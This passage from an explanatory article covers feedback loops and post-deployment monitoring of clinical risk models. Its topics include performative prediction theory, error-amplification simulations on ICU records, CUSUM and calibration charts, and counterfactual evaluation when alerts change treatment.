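Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two versions' parameters differ by some amount, the distributions of records they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The difference between distributions is measured by the "earth mover's distance", which is based on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss. When curvature is high, a change in the data moves the best-fitting parameters only a little. The condition therefore requires the model's influence on the data to be weak enough that each retraining brings the parameters closer to the stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026),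 a survey of the field, states that after t rounds the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial distance.

Suppose the invented hospital removes the threshold and shows nurses the score itself, and they respond in proportion to it. If θ is the score for the high-risk group, let the group's observed risk be 29.6% − 0.5θ, so that a score of 29.6% still halves the risk. With squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. Here ε is 0.5, because lowering the score by 10 percentage points raises the observed risk by 5. Successive retrainings give scores of 29.6%, 14.8%, 22.2%, 18.5% and 20.4%, and the distance from the stable point, just under 20%, halves each time.

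An alert threshold violates the theorem's condition. If the score falls from 20.1% to 19.9%, the alert stops and the observed risk jumps from 14.8% to 29.6%, so no finite ε can bound the response. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can then fail to converge, though it doesn't always, and it does converge for the alert with a 10% threshold. Many ward alerts use thresholds, and the theorem does not guarantee that retraining will converge for them.

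A stable model also need not be a good one. The stable score of 19.8% is perfectly calibrated, but nurses respond to it less strongly than they did to 29.6%, so 267 of the 1,350 patients deteriorate each year instead of 200. The stable model is less accurate, too, by the measure the team used to train it. Its average squared error in use is 0.159, compared with 0.148 for the original, because the original's exaggerated scores made deterioration rarer and so easier to predict.

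Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable model, meaning the only one that retraining leaves unchanged, can be the worst one available. In their toy problem, a deployed model's average loss is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, this is −0.25θ², which is highest, and so worst, at θ = 0. The convergence condition holds, and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A team that started at θ = 1 would see its loss in use rise from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, on the way to 0, even though each retrained version would fit the latest data as well as possible.

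Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models lie close to the best ones when the data respond weakly to the model. Miller and colleagues do not dispute the proof, but they show that the guaranteed distance can be too large to rule out any model. The theory also defines the "best" model as the one with the smallest prediction errors, which may not be the one that leaves a hospital's patients healthiest. For example, a model might predict deaths very accurately if its predictions led staff to deny care to everyone with a poor prognosis.

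*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the case closest to the deterioration alert, in which a team replaces a risk score that clinicians already act on. The old score helped cause the outcomes in the training data, so when the team removes it, the new score is miscalibrated from its first day. Liley and colleagues show that repeated updating can either settle on scores that predict their own effect or swing between two values, as the two-score alert does, and they consider both results undesirable.

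### Simulations with intensive care records

To estimate how much damage retraining might do, researchers have replayed old patient records as if a model had been influencing care.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies loops in which a model's mistakes become labels. In its scenario, a model in intensive care wrongly identifies a patient as terminally ill, clinicians switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The scenario comes from the group's 2020 paper, *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare*, which introduced the problem and tried simple remedies, such as leaving every flagged patient out of the retraining data.

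The 2022 study trained neural networks of different sizes, and a simple logistic regression, to predict death within 48 hours, using about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital patients. Each model was first trained on the earliest three years of data, then updated once a year through 2019 and tested on the following year's patients. In most runs, the record of every survivor who triggered a false alarm was changed to a death, to simulate a deliberate worst case in which staff always act on the model's predictions and acting on a mistaken one is always fatal.

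When an outcome is rare, false labels can quickly outnumber real ones. Under the same assumption, the invented hospital would record the alert's 950 false alarms as deteriorations alongside the 500 real ones, so about two-thirds of the recorded deteriorations would be the model's own mistakes. Judged by those records, all 1,350 alerts would look correct. Adam and colleagues warn that a model can seem stable or improving in this way while it learns to predict its own output.

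The initial false-alarm rate strongly affected later performance. A threshold chosen to maximize the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, gave false alarms for 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold lowered this to 9% and led to better average performance after 2002. Flexible models also deteriorated faster, because they could fit the false labels more closely. With a 20% false-alarm rate, the largest network's performance fell much further than that of logistic regression, although the network would have been the better model if its errors had not contaminated the data.

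Human correction helped more than expected from the number of errors corrected. Adam and colleagues compared two models. The first had a 10% false-alarm rate, and all its errors became labels. The second had a 20% rate, but half its errors, chosen at random, were corrected before they became labels. Both began with about the same number of false labels, yet the second deteriorated considerably less. Raising a threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removes some that the model was confident about. This is encouraging for hospitals where nurses and doctors question alerts, provided that they catch confident errors as often as doubtful ones, which they may not do if they have already seen the prediction.

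The team's choice of which records to keep mattered more than how often it updated the model. In a parallel test on income data, frequent updates did no more harm than occasional ones when the training set kept all the old records. Frequent updates did more harm when each one used only recent records, because contaminated records then made up a larger share of the training data.

The simulation treats a real death and a mistaken entry identically, since both change a 0 in the data to a 1. Its results therefore apply to self-fulfilling prophecies and copied labels, but not to prevented outcomes, which Adam and colleagues exclude as a different problem. They also point out that a silent trial, in which a model runs on live patients without showing clinicians its predictions, can't reveal error amplification, because clinicians have no chance to act on the predictions.

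In a 2023 simulation, Akhil Vaid and colleagues examined how hospital data would change if models' predictions led staff to prevent some of the predicted outcomes. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three scenarios.

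| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If the invented alert lost 9% of its specificity and kept its sensitivity, its false alarms would rise from 950 to about 1,720 a year. A 39% loss would raise them to about 4,280. This wide range suggests that the damage from retraining depends heavily on local conditions, which is a reason to take seriously the researchers' advice to simulate an updating strategy at each hospital before using it.

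In the scenarios with two models, the problem extends beyond retraining. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so a kidney model alters the records from which a team might later build a mortality model. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world". At the invented hospital, the deterioration alert would already have changed the treatment of many of the patients whose records a team would use to build its first sepsis model. The team might still assume that its data were free of feedback because no sepsis model had ever run there. To identify the affected records, it would need to know which patients any model had flagged and what staff did next. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track this.

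### Models that stay accurate while causing harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can cause harm without its accuracy falling, even if it is never retrained. A hospital therefore can't rely on a drop in accuracy to detect a harmful model.

In their main example, a cancer center offers palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the center decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. The model correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumors a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping most.

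With invented figures for 200 patients, the result might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, of 100 with slow-growing tumors | 60 | 60 |
| Alive at six months, of 100 with fast-growing tumors | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises because it gets better at distinguishing patients who will live from those who will die. A committee that tracked only the AUROC would conclude that the deployment had gone well.

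van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients does not change. If treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome, discrimination cannot fall after deployment. It stays the same or rises, whether the new policy helps or harms. When the hospital used to treat everyone, the change takes a helpful treatment away from the patients with the worse prognosis, so the policy does harm. Numerical experiments produced harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, without extreme assumptions about how well the treatment worked.

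The deterioration alert shows the reverse. For a model with only two scores, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the invented alert starts with an AUROC of 0.85. After treatment prevents 200 deteriorations, the records contain 300 cases, of which the alert flagged 200. Measured sensitivity drops to 66.7% and specificity to 88.1%, so the AUROC falls to 0.77. An oversight committee could easily withdraw the alert for poor performance even though it was preventing 200 deteriorations a year.

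Calibration can mislead in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same simple setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it begins to guide treatment, it has not changed any patient's chance of the outcome. Either the model did not change treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients whom the change neither helped nor harmed. If 29.6% of flagged patients at the invented hospital still deteriorated after a year of alerts, the predictions would look excellent even though the nurses' responses had not lowered the patients' risk.

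Outside the simple setting of the proofs, an AUROC can fall because the patients changed or a data feed broke, so a fall does not by itself show that a model is helping patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that beneficial use might explain disappointing results such as those of the first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, but they offer no evidence that it did. To find out whether a model helps patients, they recommend trials that randomly give some clinicians access to it and compare patients' outcomes.

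### Evidence from live hospitals

Almost everything known about these loops comes from theory or simulation. Perdomo, Miller, Liley and their colleagues proved theorems, and the experiments in *Performative Prediction* concern loan applicants. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. Adam's and Vaid's teams used real patients' records but had to assume how staff would respond to the predictions and what effect that would have. Their figures therefore show how bad a loop could be under those assumptions and don't measure the effects of loops in practice.

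*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that bias-amplifying loops had appeared in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Seven years later, Balcarcel and colleagues still used hypothetical patients to explain the problem. Nobody appears to have followed a complete loop in a live hospital, from an alert to a changed outcome to a retrained model that performed worse as a result. Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis of the real estate website Zillow, whose price estimates amplified errors in house prices.

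The closest hospital evidence comes from Vanderbilt's readmission model. It may have overpredicted readmissions, but Davis and colleagues could not tell whether drift or better care was the cause. Even if care was improving, the model may not have been the reason, since the center calculated its score at discharge and intended it for comparing the quality of care, not for choosing treatment. Vanderbilt's suicide risk model is more likely to change the data it learns from, because clinicians see its warnings at the start of a visit and the center planned to retrain it on recent data. If a clinician acts on a warning and prevents a suicide attempt, the warning looks like a false alarm in that data. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on such records may remove useful signals from a model, but they do not report that this has happened at Vanderbilt.

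The lack of measured cases is only weak reassurance. Most clinical models in use are locked, so few have been retrained on data that their own alerts changed. When a model is retrained on such data, the hospital can't tell which patients would have deteriorated without the alert, and the damage to the model looks like ordinary drift.

Staff may also ignore so many alerts that no loop forms. At the large health system mentioned earlier, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts. If nurses at the invented hospital acted on 13% of alerts, and treatment still averted half of the deteriorations among those patients, they would prevent 26 deteriorations instead of 200. The observed risk among flagged patients would be 27.7%, close to the predicted 29.6%, so retraining would do almost no harm. A campaign that persuaded nurses to act on every alert would prevent many more deteriorations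 in its first year, but the next retraining could then switch the alert off.

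## Monitoring a deployed model for loss of accuracy

The software keeps running normally during dataset shift and feedback loops, so staff discover these problems only by comparing recent data with older data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Monitoring is difficult mainly because the data that arrive soonest reveal the least about accuracy.

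### What a hospital can watch, and how soon

The timings below are rough estimates for the invented hospital, assuming a large change.

| What staff watch | Time to notice | What a change may mean | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds and missing values | Hours to a day | A broken connection or renamed field | How much the predictions suffer |
| Inputs | Days to weeks | Different patients, tests or equipment | Whether the predictions are worse |
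| Scores | Days to weeks | A change in inputs that the model relies on | Whether patients' real risks changed too |
| Alert rate | One to two weeks | More or less work for nurses | What share of the alerts is correct |
| Accuracy | Months | Better or worse predictions | The cause |

The hospital's 1,350 alerts a year average about 26 a week, and chance moves the weekly count by about five either way. A 43% rise, like the one across 24 hospitals in early 2020, would bring it to 37, which would be noticeable within a week or two. But Cabanillas Silva and colleagues saw no surge in alerts during the pandemic in the models they followed, so a major disruption doesn't always produce one.

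Mayo Clinic's staff watch most of these signals for Control Tower, a model that estimates which hospital patients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes the routine. The model takes 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. Every Monday and Thursday, an analyst spends five to ten minutes on a web page that compares the last two weeks' scores and inputs with the training data. The page also charts missing values and the number of model runs each day, since a day with no runs suggests a broken data pipeline. The team had no ready record of which patients needed palliative care, so it had to infer any loss of accuracy from the scores and inputs.

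The team used the charts to find a fault that could have been mistaken for a change in care. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin tests, which the model did not recognize because it was missing from the training data. As a result, the tests seemed to be declining gradually. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. Most of the other errors in the team's log were more mundane, such as server restarts, an expired certificate and a nightly database update that ran late.

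### Why input drift is a weak guide to accuracy

Some input drift is harmless, either because the model already predicts the new patients' risks correctly or because it barely uses the changed input. Faust and colleagues rank inputs by their importance to the model, so that analysts can deal with the most important ones first. A statistical test can also flag drift that is real but too small to change any decision if there is enough data, as there is for Control Tower, which runs more than a million times in two weeks.

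Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a hospital cuts its night staff, so patients with early infections wait longer for treatment. They arrive with the same vital signs as before and the model gives them the same scores, but more of them deteriorate. This is called concept shift, and charts of the inputs or scores would not reveal it.

Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. If M₀ is the model's performance before deployment and M₁ its performance now, the second test looks for evidence that

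M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest loss the hospital is willing to accept. With a margin of five percentage points, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 77% would not count as a failure, however certain the hospital was that it had happened. The scheme runs the performance test only after finding a change in the data, which saves the work of collecting outcomes. But the saving has a limit, because detecting concept shift requires outcomes too.

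### How many outcomes it takes

About 500 of the invented hospital's patients deteriorate each year, or roughly 40 a month. (This count sets aside the effect of treatment on outcomes, which needs methods of its own.) If the alert's true sensitivity is 80%, the standard error of one month's measurement, meaning its typical variation by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.063

or about six percentage points. A fall to 70% is only 1.6 times as large. An alert that had not changed at all would still measure 70% or lower in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year. And if its sensitivity really had fallen to 70%, about 31% of months would still show 75% or higher.

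One month of data therefore can't reliably reveal the fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need data on about 110 deteriorations, which would take nearly three months to collect. Even that number assumes staff know the original rate of 80% exactly.

A loss of accuracy takes much longer to detect in a subgroup. If one in ten deteriorating patients speaks little English, the hospital sees about four such cases a month. An estimate from one month of these cases has a standard error of 20 percentage points, and collecting 110 cases takes more than two years.

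Even national data can include too few patients from a subgroup to show precisely how well a model works for them. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models to predict complications after surgery at US veterans' hospitals. Their initial test set contained about 34,000 operations, but few of the patients were women. For deaths within 30 days, the AUROC was 0.023 higher for women than for men, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.218 lower to 0.122 higher. The model could therefore work much worse for women than for men, or it could work better.

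Sometimes the hospital can't define the subgroup. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that a model may end up serving mainly one kind of patient from its original test population, and that hospitals often don't record the characteristic that distinguishes those patients.

### A control chart for missed patients

Control charts let a hospital check a model as data arrive, without waiting for a fixed number of cases. The charts, which come from manufacturing, plot a statistic and signal when it crosses a limit. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends them for telling a real change in a clinical model from ordinary variation. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from case to case, so it will eventually detect even a small change if the change lasts.

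Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, give a version for yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to the deterioration alert, it adds a weight W for each patient who deteriorates:

- If the alert missed the patient, W = ln[OR / (1 − p + OR × p)]
- If the alert caught the patient, W = ln[1 / (1 − p + OR × p)]

Here p is the normal miss rate, 20%. OR is the odds ratio, which sets the size of the change the chart looks for. A fall in sensitivity to 70% would raise the odds of a miss from 0.25 to 0.43, so OR is 1.71. Each miss then adds 0.405, and each catch subtracts 0.134. After patient t, the running total is

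Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

The total can't fall below zero, so a long good spell can't build up credit that hides a later failure. The chart signals when the total reaches a limit, h. With h = 2, a bad run might look like this:

| Patient | Alert | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Missed | +0.405 | 0.811 |
| 4 | Caught | −0.134 | 0.677 |
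| 5 | Missed | +0.405 | 1.083 |
| 6 | Missed | +0.405 | 1.488 |
| 7 | Caught | −0.134 | 1.355 |
| 8 | Missed | +0.405 | 1.760 |
| 9 | Missed | +0.405 | 2.166 (signal) |

Six misses in nine patients would suggest something abrupt, such as a broken data feed, and the chart would catch it in about a week. A fall to 70% takes longer to show. The choice of limit trades speed against false alarms:

| Limit | Average wait for a false alarm if sensitivity stays at 80% | Average wait for a signal after a fall to 70% |
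|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 228 deteriorations (5.5 months) | 47 deteriorations (5 weeks) |
| 2.7 | 555 deteriorations (13 months) | 70 deteriorations (7 weeks) |

Sibanda and Sibanda ran a past year of births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol through a monitoring chart that tracked babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers, the normal rate was 0.60%. The chart signaled at the 755th and 1,387th deliveries, after periods with rates of 0.93% and 0.95%. One of the two signals could easily have been due to chance, because the limit they chose would produce a false alarm every 1,730 deliveries on average and the chart covered 1,966 that year. They advise checking the accuracy of the data first after any signal.

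A hospital can't simply copy another's limit, because a chart's behavior depends on the number of patients and the normal failure rate (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020, *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*). At a hospital with 200 deteriorations a year, the chart with a limit of 2.0 would take about 12 weeks to detect the same fall.

### Monitoring calibration

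Sensitivity depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Calibration monitoring uses the score itself, so it can reveal that risks are too high or too low before many patients cross the threshold. The usual tool is a calibration curve, which shows the observed risk at each predicted risk. An ordinary curve describes a fixed batch of past patients. Davis and colleagues used a dynamic curve, which changes a little with each new outcome. Its simplest form is

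ln(observed odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

For a perfectly calibrated model, a is 0 and b is 1. When a patient's outcome arrives, software moves a and b slightly in the direction that would have fitted that patient better. A second procedure controls the size of these steps, because large steps would make the curve jump with each patient and small ones would make it lag behind real changes.

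In the earlier case, where deteriorations fall from 5% of admissions to 2%, *a* would drift from 0 toward −0.95 over many patients, while *b* would stay near 1. A patient with a score of 22% would then have a risk of 9.9% on the curve, so the score would be 12 percentage points too high.

A second program, called Adwin, keeps a window of recent errors and compares the newer ones with the older ones. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older records. Davis and colleagues used a one-sided version, which ignores improvements. The team can use the remaining window to estimate when the drift began and to update the model with recent data.

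This system was run on nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023 and led to two recalibrations of the model for deaths, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. The readmission model's recalibrations were unevenly spaced, with two in 2014, two in 2020 and none after that.

The veterans' hospitals supplied about 160,000 operations a year, and a single hospital would need much longer to collect the same evidence. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients in New York, checked calibration over windows of 2,000 patients. The invented hospital takes about ten weeks to admit that many patients, and only about 100 of them would deteriorate.

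Control charts can also track calibration. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) applied a CUSUM chart to a locked model that predicts nausea after surgery, and the chart signaled during the COVID-19 pandemic. The method uses only patients who did not get extra preventive treatment, because treatment can change the outcome.

### Detecting shifts without outcomes in Toronto

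Because outcomes take time to become known, researchers have looked for ways to identify harmful data shifts without them. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested one such method on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use through August 2020.

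The detector compared the distribution of the model's outputs, rather than its raw inputs, between two groups of patients, such as those from before and after a change in testing. To detect changes over time, it used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

The detector found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to look for blood clots). After the BNP change, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.11 for patients with cancer and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases. The detector also found a shift when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not when they moved one the other way.

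Monitoring detected no shift in the model's scores when two hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test. The upgrade may have had little effect on the predictions, but stable scores don't prove that the model stayed accurate. Monitoring also detected no shift when the researchers compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years, but the moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over a long period can hide a brief change, so the length of the window partly determines which changes a hospital can detect.

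These results show that score monitoring can catch some harmful changes before anyone has counted the deaths. But the researchers mostly tested changes they already knew about, which is easier than recognizing an unknown change among daily fluctuations. Sample size also limits the method. When the detector was used to trigger updates, it worked best testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time, which would take about five weeks to collect at the invented hospital.

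### Disagreement among brain-bleed detectors

Another approach is to compare each prediction with those of other models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model, which they built to check software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five neural networks on 18,370 public scans to do the same job as the software. For each new scan, the system counts how many of the five agree with the software. It needs no access to the software's inner workings, which commercial vendors usually keep secret.

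The team tested the system on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed bleeding. The results for an FDA-cleared commercial detector were:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |

The detector was wrong on 35% of scans where at least one network disagreed, compared with 8.5% where all five agreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful reason for a radiologist to look again, although the detector was still right about most of the disputed scans.

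The detector can still be wrong when all the models agree. All six models were wrong in 138 cases, including 21 patients whose bleeding they all missed. Most of these scans showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous errors could give doctors false confidence. They don't know whether the vendor trained its detector on the same public scans, which would make shared errors more likely.

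The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeding is. In a population where 5% of patients had bleeding, reviewing the flagged scans improved accuracy by 0.41% when the detector had reported no bleeding, and 1.4% of scans got an unnecessary review. When the detector had reported bleeding, accuracy improved by 38% and 0.14% of scans got an unnecessary review. These calculations assume that radiologists correct every error they review.

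Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over months to detect drift, but they did not test this. Without outcomes, the hospital could not tell whether a rise in disagreement meant that the detector was getting worse, the scans were getting harder, or a new scanner was causing errors in the five networks but not in the detector. If the scanner caused the same errors in all six models, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. The hospital would still need radiologists to label a sample of scans, including some on which every model agreed.

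Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief on the system, recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after release. It acknowledges that uncertainty is only one part of oversight, since poor images or faulty input data can also impair a model's performance.

### False alarms and who answers them

A hospital that watches many measures will get many false alarms. Mayo's historical charts test 126 inputs at the 5% significance level. If nothing had changed, about six would still look abnormal, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%. Dividing the 5% by 126 would nearly eliminate false alarms but also hide many real changes. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

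Raising a chart's limit can prevent many false alarms while only modestly reducing and delaying detection. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a system for auditing clinical risk models for fairness, introduced a shift into 48 monitoring runs covering 16 diseases. Doubling the CUSUM limit from four standard deviations to eight reduced false alarms from 59 to 11 and detected shifts from 41 to 38. The median delay among detected shifts rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

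Ordinary variation among patients can cause false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) reports false signals in a test with children's chest X-rays, probably because children of different ages look so different. In the same work, CUSUM charts suited gradual drift, while a simple limit of three standard deviations was better for spotting a single unusual image.

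Someone has to decide what each alarm means. At Mayo, the job rotates monthly among four members of the data science team. One analyst might dismiss a 5% shift in an input that another would act on, so whoever notices a shift emails the others to discuss it. They look for faults in the data pipeline before they consider retraining the model.

Clinicians get one of four color-coded messages. Blue means the tool is working normally, and green means its layout has changed slightly. Yellow means there may be a problem, such as scores that are a day old, and staff should use their judgment. Red means they should stop using the tool until the team has fixed a problem such as an input that is missing entirely. A nurse at the invented hospital would need this kind of instruction, since she could not judge from a CUSUM total of 2.2 whether to trust tonight's alerts.

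### Worst-case loss and cumulative regret

Average accuracy can hide a few very harmful errors, or a small loss that continues for months. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes tracking both kinds of harm alongside calibration error. For the first, it uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. At the 95% level, this is the average loss among the worst 5% of cases. If the loss is the delay before treatment, and 40 patients deteriorate in a month, it is the average delay for the two patients who waited longest. It is reasonable to track this, but a figure based on two patients will vary widely from month to month.

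Cumulative regret adds up the cost of imperfect decisions over time:

R(T) = Σ [ℓ(aₜ) − ℓ(aₜ*)]

Here aₜ is the action taken at time t, aₜ* is the action that would have been best in hindsight, and ℓ is the loss from each. If the deterioration alert's sensitivity fell to 70%, a monthly chart would stay near 70%. A running total of the additional missed patients would reach about 25 after six months and 50 after a year, which makes the harm from waiting much clearer.

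Chakraborty illustrates the proposal with a simulated 12-month deployment. The AUROC stays near 0.83, while calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and the finance measure, conditional value at risk, rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both rising measures exceed their safety limits by month six. Calibration monitoring alone would have caught the problem, so the example does not show that conditional value at risk adds anything.

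Regret is also hard to calculate from hospital records, which contain only the result of the action staff took. The pneumonia patient's record, for example, can't show whether the best action in hindsight was to send the alert or to leave her nurse undisturbed.

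## Measuring accuracy when alerts change treatment

A patient's counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to her if staff or software had acted differently. For each patient at the invented hospital, let Y(1) be 1 if she deteriorates with the alert on and 0 if she doesn't, and define Y(0) the same way with the alert off. Once the alert is running, the records contain only Y(1). The pneumonia patient went home well, so her Y(1) is 0, and nobody can find out her Y(0).

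The hospital doesn't need Y(0) for any single patient. To judge the alert, it needs the average among the 1,350 flagged patients, 400 of whom would deteriorate without it:

P(Y(0) = 1 | flagged) = 400 / 1,350 = 29.6%

If treatment prevents half of those deteriorations, the records show

P(Y(1) = 1 | flagged) = 200 / 1,350 = 14.8%

To close this gap, the hospital has to add either an assumption about how staff choose whom to treat or a group of patients for whom the alert was off, because more records of the same kind won't close it.

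### Learning from untreated patients

Suppose the alert prompts an early-treatment routine that is new to the wards, and staff give it to 720 of the flagged patients. The other 630 do not get it because a doctor disagrees with the alert or is busy elsewhere. The alert does not change their care, so their outcomes are the same as they would have been without the alert. The simplest remedy is to judge the alert on these 630 patients alone.

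| Flagged patients | Total | Treated | Untreated | Untreated who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly ill | 450 | 360 | 90 | 50 |
| Not visibly ill | 900 | 360 | 540 | 90 |
| All | 1,350 | 720 | 630 | 140 |

This gives a risk of 140 / 630, or 22.2%, which is closer to the truth than 14.8% but still too low. Staff treated 80% of the visibly ill patients and only 40% of the others, so the untreated patients are healthier than flagged patients in general.

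Inverse probability weighting corrects for this. Each untreated patient counts for more if patients like her usually get treated:

Deteriorations without treatment = Σ Yᵢ / P(untreated | Xᵢ)

The sum runs over the untreated patients, and Xᵢ is what the records show about patient i. Visibly ill patients had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each one who did counts as five, and their 50 deteriorations become 250. The others had a 60% chance, so their 90 deteriorations become 150. The total is 400 out of 1,350, which recovers the 29.6% risk.

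One of the method's two assumptions is positivity, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If staff treated 441 of the 450 visibly ill patients, each of the remaining nine would stand for 50, and a single additional deterioration would raise the estimated risk by 3.7 percentage points. An accurate alert that staff trust makes this problem worse because fewer ill patients go untreated.

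Conditional exchangeability means that among patients who look alike in the records, the treated and the untreated would have fared equally well without treatment. Suppose doctors also notice mottled skin, which nobody records, and use it to choose the sickest of the visibly ill patients for treatment. If only 30 of the 90 they leave untreated then deteriorate, weighting gives a total of 300 instead of 400, and the estimated risk falls back to 22.2%, an error that nobody could detect from the records.

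Weights are not always necessary. Within each row of the table, the observed risk among untreated patients is already correct, at 55.6% for the visibly ill and 16.7% for the others. Feng and colleagues' chart for nausea after surgery uses this fact. It is built from untreated patients and tracks the observed risk at each predicted risk, so a change in the mix of those patients doesn't distort it. The chart is valid if conditional exchangeability holds or if the selection bias stays constant. For example, if untreated patients with a given score always deteriorate three percentage points less often than all patients with that score, a six-point rise among the untreated still means a six-point rise overall.

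Clinicians' trust in the model can make a failure harder to detect with this chart. In one set of simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risks changed most among high-risk patients, detection took much longer than when doctors ignored the model, because few high-risk patients remained untreated. When risks changed at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference.

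### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared ways of putting these ideas into a control chart. Their example is a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, after which a clinician may or may not schedule a follow-up appointment. They considered three things a hospital might check:

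- whether the average positive and negative predictive values stay above set limits (negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who avoid the outcome)
- whether those values stay above limits in each of several subgroups
- whether the predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks in any subgroup

For each, they simulated one chart that used ordinary records and another that used data from patients whose follow-up was assigned partly at random. They also ran a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment. They tested 12 variations of a sudden change in the true risks after the 500th patient.

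The naive chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but only because treatment had lowered the measured positive predictive value before anything went wrong. In other variations it was among the slowest. Of the charts that adjusted for treatment, the check for overly extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change. It needs no inverse weights, so a few rare patients can't dominate it. But staff may find its result hard to interpret, and it may signal because the model was poorly calibrated for a small subgroup from the start.

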